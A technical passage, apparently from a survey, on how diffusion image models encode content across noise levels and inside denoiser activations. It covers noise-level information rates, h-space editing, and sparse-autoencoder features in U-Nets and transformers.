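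The structure in starting noise can be quite local. *Penalizing Boundary Activation for Object Completeness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes work by Mao and colleagues, who found that certain blocks of starting noise tend to produce particular content, and that they could control a region of the image by changing the blocks. This fits the two-pixel calculation, in which each noise value belongs mainly to one place in the image. By contrast, a single coordinate of a VAE's code can change the whole picture.

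The noise does not always determine the layout, however. *EliGen* (2025) presents a system that also takes a position for each object. Changing the seed then left the objects in place and altered their details. Similarly, once Preechakul and colleagues added their learned code, the noise affected only minor details. The noise seems to determine whatever the other inputs leave open: everything when the model takes no prompt, much of the layout when there is only text, and finer details when the layout is also given.

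More recent work examines how well a starting noise suits a prompt. Guidance is a setting that controls how strongly the sampler follows the text. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) reports that some noises give images that match the prompt even under weak guidance, while others give images that drift from it even under strong guidance. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) calls the starting noise a "semantic determinant", citing studies in which successful noises for a prompt were often confined to small, sparse regions. Researchers therefore sample many noises and keep the best, or adjust one by gradient descent. *Golden RPG* (2026) describes a faster method, in which a small network takes a random noise and a prompt and outputs a correction to the noise.

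These results show that the starting noise can affect what appears in a picture as well as where it appears. But they concern whole noise samples or patches of noise, and how well these work with a particular prompt. If a VAE latent controls size, changing it makes the object larger or smaller in many different images, so it can be used without knowing the other latents' values. A noise sample that reliably produces a tulip for one prompt does not provide a comparable way to make images more or less tulip-like.

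## What information survives at each noise level

Adding noise to an image limits how much information the result can carry about the original. Like a VAE's KL term, the noise limits the rate, but its limit varies with the step. When the noising rule produces the states, $x_1$ retains nearly all the information about the image and $x_T$ retains almost none.

### A hierarchical VAE with a fixed encoder

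If we treat the noisy states as latent codes and the noising rule as their encoder, the bound that VAEs maximise turns into a diffusion loss. With the sign reversed, so that training minimises it, Ho and colleagues write it as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x_T|x_0)\,\|\,p(x_T)\big) + \sum_{t=2}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x_{t-1}|x_t,x_0)\,\|\,p(x_{t-1}|x_t)\big) - \log p(x_0|x_1),$$

averaged over the noise. The first term measures what is left of the image in $x_T$. It came to about 0.00001 bits per pixel value in their experiments, and training can't change it. Each term in the sum compares two predictions of $x_{t-1}$ from $x_t$: one that also uses the original image, and the denoiser's, which doesn't. Both are normal distributions with fixed variances, so only the distance between their means depends on training. That distance is a weighted version of the error in the noise estimate. The last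 term is the reconstruction term.

A VAE with a single code has one KL term per image, while a diffusion model has one for every step, and the number of steps can grow without limit. *A Variational Perspective on Diffusion-Based Generative Models and Score Matching* (2021) shows that training a diffusion model in continuous time amounts to training an infinitely deep hierarchical VAE.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker cite findings that ordinary hierarchical VAEs typically could not use more than two layers of latents if the encoder computed each layer only from the one below, and that the remaining layers collapsed to the prior. They partly blame the learned encoder, which keeps changing while the decoder learns from it. In a diffusion model, the schedule sets how much information each noisy state holds, so the states cannot collapse in this way.

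The fixed encoder also explains why a diffusion model's latents become less informative with depth, while those of a learned hierarchy become more semantic. If each layer is computed from the one before it, no layer can contain more information about the image than its predecessor, whether or not the encoder is learned. But a learned encoder can discard details such as the texture of a dog's fur and re-express the rest so that "dog" is easy to read off. A diffusion encoder only multiplies the image by a number and adds noise, so whatever is hard to read from the pixels is at least as hard to read from $x_t$. There are exceptions, such as *DiffEnc* (2023), which gives a diffusion model a learned encoder.

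### Two pixels under noise

Suppose a direction in the space of images has variance $\lambda$, and let $\rho = a_t^2/s_t^2$ be the signal-to-noise ratio. After noising, the variance in that direction is $a_t^2\lambda + s_t^2$, of which $s_t^2$ is noise. For normally distributed images, the noisy state therefore holds

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + \rho\lambda)$$

nats about that direction. In the two-pixel example, brightness has variance 1.9 and contrast has variance 0.1.

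| Signal-to-noise ratio | Brightness (nats) | Contrast (nats) | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.63 | 1.20 | 3.83 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 0.35 | 1.84 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.09 |

As in a VAE, the direction with more variance keeps more information. Generation proceeds from the bottom of the table to the top, so brightness is settled before contrast. The state holds 0.53 nats about brightness at a ratio of 1, but doesn't hold that much about contrast until the ratio reaches 19.

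However, noise never removes a direction completely, as a VAE can. With a beta of 4, the VAE's code carried 1.13 nats about brightness and none about contrast. A noisy state with 1.13 nats about brightness has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 4.5 and also carries 0.18 nats about contrast. The best reconstruction from that state has a squared error of 0.27. A learned code that used all 1.31 nats for brightness would lower the error to 0.24. Noise is a slightly inefficient way to limit the rate because it is equally strong in every direction.

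For the same reason, no coordinate of the noisy state specialises in brightness. The ordering comes from the data, not from training.

*Lossy Compression with Gaussian Diffusion* (Theis, Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) shows that noisy pixels can still be a workable code for an image. The method transmits pixels with noise added, then reconstructs the image with a diffusion model. It has no learned encoder, but on 64 × 64 photographs it outperformed HiFiC, the leading generative compression method of the time.

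### Rate and distortion in photographs

Ho and colleagues made the first measurements of this kind on photographs in 2020. They imagined sending a CIFAR-10 image one noisy state at a time, starting with the noisiest, $x_T$, to a receiver who has the denoiser. The KL terms give the number of bits each state would need, and the receiver can estimate the clean image at any point. The table gives their rates converted to bits per image, along with signal-to-noise ratios calculated from their noise schedule.

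| Steps completed, of 1,000 | Signal-to-noise ratio | Bits received so far | Typical pixel error (0–255 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.007 | 2.5 | 54 |
| 500 | 0.08 | 22 | 38 |
| 700 | 0.65 | 88 | 24 |
| 800 | 1.9 | 166 | 18 |
| 900 | 8.5 | 368 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 5,455 | 0.95 |

Halfway through, the receiver has 22 bits, enough to distinguish about four million possibilities. The last hundred steps account for 93% of the bits. As with a VAE, these figures are upper bounds on the information in each state, because they include the extra bits caused by the denoiser's errors.

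Encoding all the states takes 1.78 bits per pixel value. Correcting the remaining errors, which average about one brightness level, would take another 1.97 bits. Ho and colleagues concluded that more than half of the full description of an image describes differences that nobody can see.

The 2020 figures imply that compressing CIFAR-10 losslessly takes 3.75 bits per pixel value, but *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) does it in 2.37, so the exact split between visible and invisible detail is out of date. The 2020 scheme was also only a thought experiment, because nobody could send the noisy states efficiently. *Progressive Compression with Universally Quantized Diffusion Models* (2024) made the idea work in practice by changing the type of noise.

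Ho and colleagues also generated several faces from a single shared $x_t$. Faces generated from the same $x_{1000}$ differed greatly, but those from the same $x_{750}$ shared attributes such as gender, hair colour and pose. They did so even though the image in $x_{750}$ has only about 6% of its original strength and is invisible.

The variance formula explains why such a faint image can determine so much. A feature that affects many pixels together has a very large variance in its own direction. Suppose each of the 196,608 values in a 256 × 256 image has variance 1, and overall brightness accounts for a tenth of that variance. The variance in the brightness direction is then about 19,700. At step 750 the signal-to-noise ratio is only 0.0034, but the state still holds 2.1 nats of information about brightness. It would hold almost no information about a detail confined to one pixel.

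### How much of the information concerns the label

Coarse features survive more noise than fine ones, but a feature can be coarse without being meaningful. In *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models*, Premkumar (2026) tested the connection between coarseness and meaning using class labels, such as which digit an image shows.

Premkumar defines the information a diffusion model's network stores as the KL divergence between the distribution of images and pure noise, and estimates it by adding up the squared size of the network's output over all noise levels. The network is set up to output zero if the data are already noise. For the two-pixel images, it stores 0.83 nats. Each pixel on its own already has the same distribution as the noise, so the network only has to store the correlation between them. If the contrast variance were 0.001 instead of 0.1, with each pixel's variance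 still 1, the network would store 3.11 nats. This amount grows without limit as the two pixels become identical. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are nearly identical, so fine texture accounts for much of the information the network stores.

Premkumar then measured the information that images carry about their labels by running the denoiser with and without the label and adding up the squared differences between the two outputs. At low noise both outputs become very large but are almost the same, so they nearly cancel when subtracted.

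| Dataset | Stored by the network (nats) | About the label, estimated (nats) | Largest possible value (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 2,018 | 4.1 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-10, photographs | 7,776 | 7.5 | 2.30 |
| Tiny ImageNet, photographs | 29,586 | 9.3 | 5.30 |

Premkumar puts the ratio at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, although the raw ratio for MNIST is about 1 in 490. The label estimates are clearly too high, because ten labels cannot carry more than $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats. Premkumar attributes this to imperfect training. Replacing the estimates with this maximum gives ratios of at most 1 in 880, 1 in 3,400 and 1 in 5,600, which strengthens the point.

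Still, the ratio does not measure how much of a picture is meaningful. Ten labels leave out pose, setting and nearly everything else a person would describe. The stored total also depends on the smallest noise level included in the sum, because finer distinctions between nearly identical pixels always take more information.

### Codes from two ranges of noise

Premkumar added two learned codes to a diffusion model to find out where in the process the label information enters. The denoiser received one code at low noise levels and the other at high noise levels. Separate encoders computed the codes from the image. They were trained together with the denoiser and without labels, so each code came to contain whatever helped most with denoising in its own range.

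The first split came a tenth of the way through the noising process, where the signal-to-noise ratio is about 11. On MNIST, where each code had 20 numbers, a two-dimensional map of the high-noise codes showed separate clusters for the digits. The low-noise codes showed no such structure on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

Premkumar then moved the split in stages to nine-tenths of the way through, training a new model each time and estimating how much label information each code contained. As the low-noise range widened, its code gradually gained label information and the high-noise code lost it, so there is no sharp boundary between "detail" and "meaning".

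Low-noise states contain more information about the digit than any other states, since a digit is still legible through a little noise. The low-noise code can leave the digit out because it is already visible in the denoiser's input. The experiment measures the information that each range of noise levels adds, not the total accumulated by that point, so the digit's absence from the code doesn't show that it is absent from the low-noise states.

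Encoder depth is also a possible confound. Premkumar gave the high-noise encoder more layers, so each of its outputs drew on a larger area of the image, which could have made whole digits easier to recognise. The label information shifted between the codes as their ranges changed, which partly addresses this concern. Swapping the two encoders would test it more directly.

Premkumar uses the same result to explain guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the denoiser's outputs with and without a prompt or label. That difference is largest at high noise, so guidance mostly affects what the picture shows and has less influence on its texture.

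### When a concept becomes fixed

In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) changed a text-to-image model's prompt partway through generation to test how late a concept can still be added. For example, the prompt switches from "a realistic photo of a person" to "a realistic photo of an old person", and a vision-language model then checks whether the person in the finished picture is old. Repeating this with 100 seeds at each switching time gives the probability that a concept introduced at that time appears in the picture.

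The study tested about 800 combinations of concept and context on five models. It discarded seeds where the concept appeared unrequested and, where necessary, steered the model away from the concept before the switch. As the models went from pure noise to a finished image, style, weather, season, time of day and colour became fixed first. Age and gender generally followed in the middle, and accessories came later.

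In Stable Diffusion 2.1, adding an accessory worked 70% of the time if the switch came at 0.58, and 50% of the time if it came at 0.46. These times were 0.53 and 0.41 for Stable Diffusion XL, and 0.62 and 0.53 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. For other physical traits in Stable Diffusion 3.5, the success rate was 50% at a much earlier switch time, 0.69.

How early a concept must be added during denoising also depends on the scene, so a concept has no fixed noise level. A horse had to be added to a living room earlier than a cat did, and medical scrubs had to be added earlier to a street than to a hospital. One plausible reason is that a half-finished living room contains few shapes that could still become a horse.

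The results were similar when Sammani and colleagues reworded the prompts, and four vision-language models gave similar curves for animals. Sammani and colleagues also report that models based on flow matching fix concepts earlier than other diffusion models, but this comparison is less secure because it measures time by step number. Halfway through, the basic flow-matching rule gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, while Ho and colleagues' schedule gives 0.08. Some of the difference may therefore come from the schedules, and plotting the curves against signal-to-noise ratio would show how much.

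When a concept is decided depends on whether it is being added or removed. When the model started with the concept in its prompt and then switched to the neutral prompt, removal usually stopped working considerably earlier than insertion did. For a period, then, a model may still be able to add glasses to a bare face but no longer be able to remove them from a face that has them.

In image editing, switching the prompt at the point where insertion succeeds half the time preserved the original picture better and matched the requested change more closely than two existing methods, according to automatic similarity scores. Earlier switches made stronger edits but changed more of the rest of the picture.

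### Noise level instead of coordinate

In a VAE, someone who wants to change an object's size looks for the coordinate that controls it. In a diffusion model, they also have to choose the noise level at which to make the change. Changing the prompt at high noise can alter the season, while changing it at lower noise may add a hat without affecting the season.

A noisy state differs from a VAE's bottleneck in several ways. A VAE's reconstruction lacks whatever its code leaves out, except what the decoder can guess. In a diffusion model, information missing from a noisy state can still enter the image later, through the prompt or fresh noise. The rate limit also applies only to states that the noising rule produces. In a sampler that adds no fresh noise, every state, including the starting noise, determines the final image for a given prompt.

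Noise levels also separate concepts much less finely than VAE latent coordinates can. Age and gender become fixed during roughly the same part of the process, so timing an intervention to change one risks changing the other. If a diffusion model does separate them, it must do so through how the denoiser processes the noisy state at a given step.

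## Where concepts are found inside a denoising network

If a diffusion model separates concepts more finely than noise levels do, it does so in the denoiser's activations, which the network recomputes at every step. The h-space, the narrow middle layer of a U-Net, is the part of a denoiser that most resembles a VAE's bottleneck.

### Editing the middle layer

In *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) edited images by changing the h-space activations of trained diffusion models without modifying their weights. Their method, Asyrp (asymmetric reverse process), relies on the two parts of a DDIM step, which are $a_{t-1}\,\hat{x}_0$ for the clean image and $s_{t-1}\,\hat{e}$ for the noise.

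To edit a photograph, the method finds its starting noise by DDIM inversion and then generates the image again. At each step in the early part of generation, it does the following:

1. Run the denoiser as usual and keep the noise estimate $\hat{e}$.
2. Run the denoiser again with a shift $\Delta h_t$ added to the h-space activations, and use this run to estimate the clean image $\hat{x}_0$.
3. Combine the altered $\hat{x}_0$ with the unaltered $\hat{e}$.

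*GeoNaviDiff* (2026), which still builds on h-space, describes the full schedule. The shift applies only at the noisiest steps, ordinary denoising follows, and the last steps add fresh noise.

The method alters only one part of the step because altering both would nearly cancel the edit. If the shift changes the noise estimate by $\delta$, the estimate of the clean image changes by $-(s_t/a_t)\,\delta$. For two neighbouring states with $a_t = 0.60$, $s_t = 0.80$, $a_{t-1} = 0.62$ and $s_{t-1} = 0.785$, altering both parts moves $x_{t-1}$ by $-0.042\,\delta$, while altering only the clean-image part moves it by $-0.827\,\delta$, about 20 times as far. A larger shift in both parts should therefore work too. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that scaling the direction gives very similar edits without the second run of the denoiser.

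Kwon and colleagues found four regularities in h-space:

- Homogeneity: the same shift has the same effect on different images.
- Linearity: a larger shift makes a larger change, and adding two shifts combines their effects.
- Robustness: shifted activations still give realistic images.
- Consistency across timesteps: much the same shift works at different steps.

The experiments covered three U-Net architectures and datasets of faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and faces in artworks. Each dataset contains one kind of picture, so the regularities may be weaker in a model that generates all kinds of pictures.

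The first two regularities resemble properties that people value in a disentangled VAE. But they are regularities of directions that usually mix many activations, so researchers have to search for these directions, as they do in GANs.

In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) used the denoiser's inner features to find editing directions in the noisy state $x_t$ itself. Each direction is defined locally, around one $x_t$ at one step.

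### Routes around the middle layer

Skip connections let information bypass h-space. In *Unleashing the Potential of the Semantic Latent Space in Diffusion Models*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) generated a clean photograph while replacing its h-space activations with those of a hazy version. The output did not change significantly, which they attribute to the skip connections.

This is only a remark about why they chose another method, and they give no measurements. The two photographs also showed the same scene, so the swap could at most have added haze. A stronger test would be to swap between unrelated photographs and measure how the output changes.

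They instead trained a separate decoder for each noise level to rebuild clean photographs from h-space activations. They then gave these decoders the activations of hazy photographs. At low noise, the output showed the scene. Around step 500 of 1,000, it mostly showed the haze, and at the highest noise levels the activations had no clear pattern.

H-space therefore contains a lot of information about the image, even though replacing its contents hardly affected the output. In a small VAE, information about the image can reach the decoder only through the code. In a U-Net, a researcher may be able to read the scene from a layer while the denoiser gets the same information through another path.

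Edits through h-space can still work, because a layer can influence an image without determining it. Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024), in *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, put the content of one image into another by combining the two images' h-space features. Asyrp adds a shift selected for its effect, repeats it over many steps and keeps the two parts of each step from cancelling, whereas Yang and colleagues inserted the natural activations of a very similar image.

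The regularity across timesteps is also consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that the contents of h-space change with the noise level. Adding the same shift can have the same effect at two steps even if the activations usually carry different information at each.

Diffusion transformers (DiTs) have no such middle layer. They divide the noisy state into patches and pass one vector per patch through a stack of blocks of the same width. If diffusion models had editable concepts because of h-space, DiTs should lack them.

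### Structure, content and surface

Schaerf tested the layers of several diffusion models by generating two images in parallel. At every step, Schaerf inserted one layer's representation from the second image into the generation of the first. Repeating this for each layer showed which aspects of the second image transferred to the first.

In almost every model, some layers mainly affected the structure of the image, others its content, and others its colours and surface details.

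The positions of these layers varied widely between models. The most important layers were late in the U-Net's first half in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, in the middle and early second half in Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), and entirely in the second half in Kandinsky. In most models the content layers came before the surface layers, but in Stable Diffusion 1.4 they came after. The division between content and surface layers also appeared in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, which are transformers.

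Different layers can handle different aspects of the image even when the network has no narrow layer, and a layer's role in one model doesn't tell us its role in another. The experiment is weaker evidence of where the network computes each aspect, because a layer's activations include contributions from earlier layers, and inserting them can carry those contributions over too.

### Splitting activations into features

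A layer may affect content as a whole without having a separate number for each concept. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most common tool for splitting its activations further. Researchers train one on a frozen generator as follows:

1. Run the generator on many prompts and record the activation vector $h$ at each place in the image.
2. Multiply $h$ by a matrix (after subtracting a learned offset) to get a score for each of, say, 5,120 features.
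3. Keep the $k$ highest scores and set the rest to zero. This is the TopK method, and other SAEs use a penalty or a threshold instead.
4. Rebuild the activations as a weighted sum of feature vectors, $h \approx b + \sum_i s_i f_i$, where $s_i$ is the score of feature $i$, $f_i$ is its vector and $b$ is the offset.
5. Adjust the matrices, the feature vectors and the offset to reduce the squared error.

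Researchers interpret feature $i$ by looking at the images and places where $s_i$ is highest. They test its effect by adding a multiple of $f_i$ to the generator's activations and letting generation continue.

The researcher imposes the sparsity in step 3. The generator's loss does not limit the number of active features, and the generator finished training before the SAE existed. A VAE's KL term, by contrast, shapes the code during training, and the decoder can use only what the code contains.

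### Features in a U-Net

*One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that generates images in one to four steps. Its U-Net has 11 transformer blocks that receive the prompt. The researchers switched off each block in turn, picked the four with the greatest effect and trained a separate SAE on what each of the four adds to the activations. The training data came from 1.5 million prompts. Each image gave a 16 × 16 grid of vectors per block, for a total of 384 million vectors per block.

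Their best SAEs had 5,120 features, with 160 active at each position. That is a small fraction, but it adds up to 40,960 active values across all positions for one block at one step. Reconstruction kept improving as they allowed more features or more active ones, so it did not indicate a natural value for either number.

To measure the features' effects, the researchers built a benchmark of 296 prompt pairs in nine categories, including changes of object, pose, colour, material and style. The prompts in each pair differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with a bunny. Both images start from the same noise. An image-segmentation model marks the pig and the bunny, and the researchers then add pig features and remove bunny features as the bunny image is generated.

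Two automatic scores measured how closely the edited image matched the new prompt and how much it differed from the original. When the edits changed the image by the same amount, those made with SAE features matched the new prompt better than those made with individual neurons in eight of the nine categories. They also did better than transferring the whole activation difference, although Surkov and colleagues call that simple method highly effective. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often moved to another part of the picture. One likely reason is that the prompt still included the object.

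Surkov and colleagues trained the SAEs on one-step generation in SDXL Turbo, but the SAEs also reconstructed activations well in four-step generation and in the 20-step SDXL base model. Because SDXL Turbo is distilled from SDXL, this is evidence that related models share features, not that diffusion models in general do.

The features most useful for changing colour, material, background and style came from a block in the second half of the U-Net, and another block in that half contributed most to the remaining categories. A block in the first half strongly affected composition when the researchers tried it by hand, but its features were rarely selected in the benchmark.

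Surkov and colleagues found that the middle block had little effect, which seems to contradict Schaerf's finding that the middle layers are among SDXL's most important. The experiments may have measured different things, because Surkov and colleagues altered only what the middle block adds. If Schaerf replaced the full activations at that point, he also replaced the contributions of the whole first half of the network.

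### Interpreting a feature and controlling an image

Adding a feature that is active on red dresses does not necessarily make a dress red. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested interpretation and control separately in diffusion transformers. They trained 150 SAEs on two one-step models, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, covering five layers, three types of SAE and five ways of preparing the activations.

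To interpret a feature, D-Scope collects the 64 image patches that activate it most, taking at most one per image. SigLIP 2, a model that places images and text in a common space, turns each patch into a vector, and D-Scope averages these vectors. A user can type "red dress" and find the feature whose average is closest to the vector for that text. The contrastive version first subtracts the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" to focus the search on the colour.

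To test whether the selected feature controls the attribute, D-Scope adds the feature's vector to the activations inside a mask around the dress at every denoising step. The prompt, starting noise, mask and sampling settings stay fixed. The benchmark has 1,000 cases, made from 100 target concepts in ten contexts each. Some source prompts don't specify the attribute, and others specify a conflicting one.

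The table compares each model's best single feature with two references. One regenerates the image from the same noise with a rewritten prompt. The other, the dense direction, uses the full difference in activations between the original and target generations. Target gain is the increase in similarity between the masked region and the requested description. Outside change is the perceptual change in the rest of the image. Both are multiplied by 1,000.

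| Model | Measure | New prompt | Dense direction | Best single feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | Target gain | 37.9 | 38.8 | 33.4 |
| | Outside change | 393 | 147 | 166 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | Target gain | 36.4 | 29.0 | 22.6 |
| | Outside change | 290 | 60 | 54 |
| SANA (teacher of SANA-Sprint) | Target gain | 39.3 | 34.8 | 30.0 |
| | Outside change | 421 | 219 | 242 |

A single feature produced up to 86% of the dense direction's gain, and it changed the rest of the image much less than a new prompt did. These results also show that a transformer without a narrow layer can have usable concept directions.

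The scores probably overstate the features' success somewhat. Xu and colleagues tried several strengths in each case and kept the one with the highest target gain. They did the same for the dense direction, but they used SigLIP 2 both to select the features and to measure their success. A feature that closely matches what SigLIP 2 scores as "red" therefore has an advantage. Human ratings or a different scoring model would show how large that advantage is.

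Selecting features by contrastive search raised the average target gain from 21.8 to 30.6 on SANA-Sprint, but it did not consistently reduce the change outside the mask. In one example, doubling the strength brought no further gain and nearly doubled the change outside the mask. Xu and colleagues suggest that such side effects persist because they choose a feature by what activates it, while its side effects depend on what its vector adds to the network.

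Accurate reconstruction is not enough for either purpose. One SAE explained 99.97% of the variance in a layer of Nitro-1-PixArt but used only 1.5% of its features. In a sample of all its features, only 0.5% were active on enough images for D-Scope to interpret them.

### Asking questions about activations

An SAE gives researchers a list of features that they then have to label. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about activations directly. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a transformer with 24 blocks, and took activations from blocks 8, 14 and 20 at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28. A small network condenses each set of activations into 64 vectors, which replace placeholders in the language model's input. Training used about 2.5 million questions and answers from 500,000 sets of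 activations.

Some questions concern details that the prompt leaves open, such as what colour the letter will be when the prompt is "capital letter a". At all three steps, the system answered more accurately than a vision-language model that saw the denoiser's current estimate of the clean image. The gap was especially large at step 6, when that estimate is still blurred. Accuracy was low when the researchers removed the activations or shuffled them between questions, so the language model was not just guessing from the wording.

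Decoding a detail from activations does not show that the denoiser uses those activations to produce it, as the h-space decoders illustrate. Yamamoto and colleagues therefore used their system to look for the parts of the denoiser that affect an attribute. They generated pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as a red or blue door, and scored 1,375 components by their estimated effect on the system's answer. They then swapped the outputs of the highest-scoring components between the two generations at every step.

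Swapping the top four components changed the attribute to the other image's value in 56% of cases, and swapping the top 32 did so in 86%, compared with 13% for 32 random components. The first block's per-patch network scored highly for every attribute, while most of the other important components differed between attributes. An attribute thus depends on a small fraction of the denoiser, but that fraction includes more than one number and more than one layer.

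Yamamoto and colleagues also adjusted the denoiser's weights until the system gave a chosen answer, such as "pencil" for the medium. With a tight limit on how much the image could change, this produced the requested attribute 41% of the time, compared with 17% for Concept Sliders, an existing method. With a looser limit, the rates were 81% and 76%. They trained on only one image model and used language models as judges without checking those judgments against people's.

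### How a feature intervention differs from a latent traversal

A feature intervention resembles a latent traversal, but it fixes different things.

| Intervention | What changes | What stays fixed | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent traversal in a VAE | One coordinate of the code | Every other coordinate | The decoder's only run |
| Asyrp | Activations throughout the middle layer | The starting noise | The noisiest steps |
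| D-Scope | One feature, inside a mask | Prompt, starting noise, mask and sampling settings | Every step |

D-Scope does not hold the other features fixed when it adds one. The addition changes the input to every later layer, and at the next step the denoiser recomputes all its activations from an altered noisy state, so unedited features can appear or disappear. In a VAE with ten latent coordinates, changing one leaves the other nine unchanged.

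Later steps can also undo an edit or enlarge it. The two-pixel images show how. Suppose an intervention moves the noisy state slightly at one step, and an ideal deterministic sampler does the rest. If the direction of the move has variance $\lambda$ in the data, the remaining steps multiply the move by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{a_t^2\lambda + s_t^2}}.$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, with $a_t^2 = s_t^2 = 0.5$, a change in brightness ($\lambda = 1.9$) grows to 1.14 times its original size, while a change in contrast ($\lambda = 0.1$) shrinks to 0.43 times. At a ratio of 100, both stay within 5% of their original size. So early edits last best if they change images in ways that images usually vary. Repeating an edit at every step, as D-Scope does, can keep it from fading.

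The size of the effect in a real model depends heavily on timing. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at three noise levels. They generated images from 10,000 captions, switching off the most active feature at one noise level at a time.

| Timestep (higher means noisier) | Share of the image covered by the most active feature | Perceptual change after switching it off |
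|---|---|---|
| 899 | 53% | 0.220 |
| 500 | 30% | 0.020 |
| 100 | 27% | 0.002 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that features at high noise represent more global concepts. The coverage figures support this. The perceptual changes are weaker evidence, because an edit at timestep 899 has much more of the denoising process left in which to spread than one at timestep 100.

Surkov and colleagues found that starting an intervention later in SDXL's denoising process preserved more of the original image. Features for style also began to work later than features for composition. A feature's effect therefore depends on the steps at which it is applied, and a description of the feature should include them.

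With prompt guidance, a feature's effect also depends on which run it is added to, because the sampler combines the noise estimates from runs with and without the prompt as $\hat{e}_{\text{without}} + w(\hat{e}_{\text{with}} - \hat{e}_{\text{without}})$. Suppose a feature shifts a noise estimate by $\delta$ and $w$ is 5. Adding the feature in both runs shifts the result by only $\delta$. Adding it only in the run with the prompt gives $5\delta$, and also subtracting it in the other run gives $9\delta$. This matches what Surkov and colleagues saw with a tiger-texture feature, which was invisible when they added it to both runs, even at double strength, and worked best when they subtracted it from the run without the prompt.

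The best place to intervene can also depend on the prompt. In *DreamReader*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained an intervention that adds spectacles to images from SDXL Turbo. It succeeded in the first half of the U-Net for a picture of Simba, but worked best in the second half for Jack Sparrow. These are only a few examples. A VAE user doesn't have to choose where to intervene, because the code has only one location.

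### Discovered or constructed?

If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a feature for "red", the generator may already have represented red separately, or the SAE may have created that division. The SAE's sparsity setting can change which features it finds. Suppose a red car produces the activations (1, 0), a blue dress produces (0, 1) and a red dress produces (1, 1). An SAE allowed to use two features at once needs only "red" and "dress", while one limited to a single feature at a time also needs "red dress". Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the activations alone are not enough to determine which set of features is right.

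Sparsity removes some of the ambiguity that a rotation leaves. If we rotate the "red" and "dress" features by 45 degrees, the red car and the blue dress each need two active features instead of one. Sparsity thus favours certain directions, much as the diagonal posterior does in a VAE. But the diagonal posterior influences how the decoder learns, while an SAE only describes a generator that is already trained.

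Kong and colleagues argue that sparsity can recover real concepts. In their account, concepts form levels, and a higher-level concept results from a particular combination of lower-level ones, as a bicycle results from wheels, a frame and handlebars in the right arrangement. They prove that, under certain conditions, any model that produces the same distribution of images with no more connections per concept must have the same concepts. Each learned variable then corresponds to exactly one true variable, although the order and scale may differ. The conditions on the true concepts are roughly these:

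- There is a smooth, invertible relation between the image on one side and the concepts at each level, together with some independent noise, on the other.
- The probabilities of lower-level concepts vary smoothly.
- Changing a higher-level concept affects its parts in sufficiently different ways.
- Connections are sparse enough that, for every lower-level concept, some group of higher-level concepts has only that one in common.

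The proof relies mainly on the last condition. Suppose bicycles have wheels and frames, while cars have wheels and doors. Wheels are the only part they share, so comparing the two isolates "wheel". The proof uses the words of the prompt to identify groups of top-level concepts, then uses the overlaps between groups to separate individual concepts. It repeats this at the next level down, with those concepts in place of the words. If knights and horses always appeared together, the method would learn them as one concept.

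This does not contradict Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem, which applies to learners that have only images and make no assumptions. Kong and colleagues add text and sparse connections.

The argument is weakest in moving from the theorem to SAEs. The theorem limits how many lower-level concepts each higher-level concept connects to, whereas an SAE limits how many features are active at one place in one image. These are different kinds of sparsity, since a feature that is active alone could still connect to hundreds of others over many images. Kong and colleagues treat the SAE's limit as an approximation of the theorem's condition. The theorem also assumes that the two models produce exactly the same distribution of images, while an SAE reconstructs activations only approximately.

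In their experiments, the results depended heavily on the limit on how many features could be active. For a picture of a cat, a loose limit gave a dense graph of concepts that was hard to interpret, and a very strict limit left out too much to explain the picture. They recommend a balance, but the theorem does not specify what the limit should be.

In the interventions, adding these directions changes images in predictable ways, which is good evidence that the directions affect what the network generates. It is less clear whether the generator divides its activations into these particular units, because a direction that mixes two natural units would also have a predictable effect. One could train many SAEs on the same layer with different seeds, sizes and sparsity limits. Features that kept returning with the same effect on images would be better candidates for units the generator itself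 uses. Repeating the test on generators trained separately on the same images would show whether the features come from the data or from one network's training.

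## What autoregressive image models have in place of a latent code

An autoregressive image model starts with only a prompt or a class label. It has neither the complete latent code that a VAE's decoder receives at the start nor the noisy version of the whole image that a denoiser works on at every step.

### Halfway through an image

If a model generates a 16 × 16 grid of tokens in raster order, then after 128 of the 256 tokens it has the prompt, the tokens for the upper half of the picture, and the activations it has computed from them. The activations add no information, because anyone with the model's weights could recompute them from the prompt and the tokens. The lower half depends on random draws that haven't happened yet, so the activations can contain at most a forecast of which lower halves are likely, given this prompt and this upper half.

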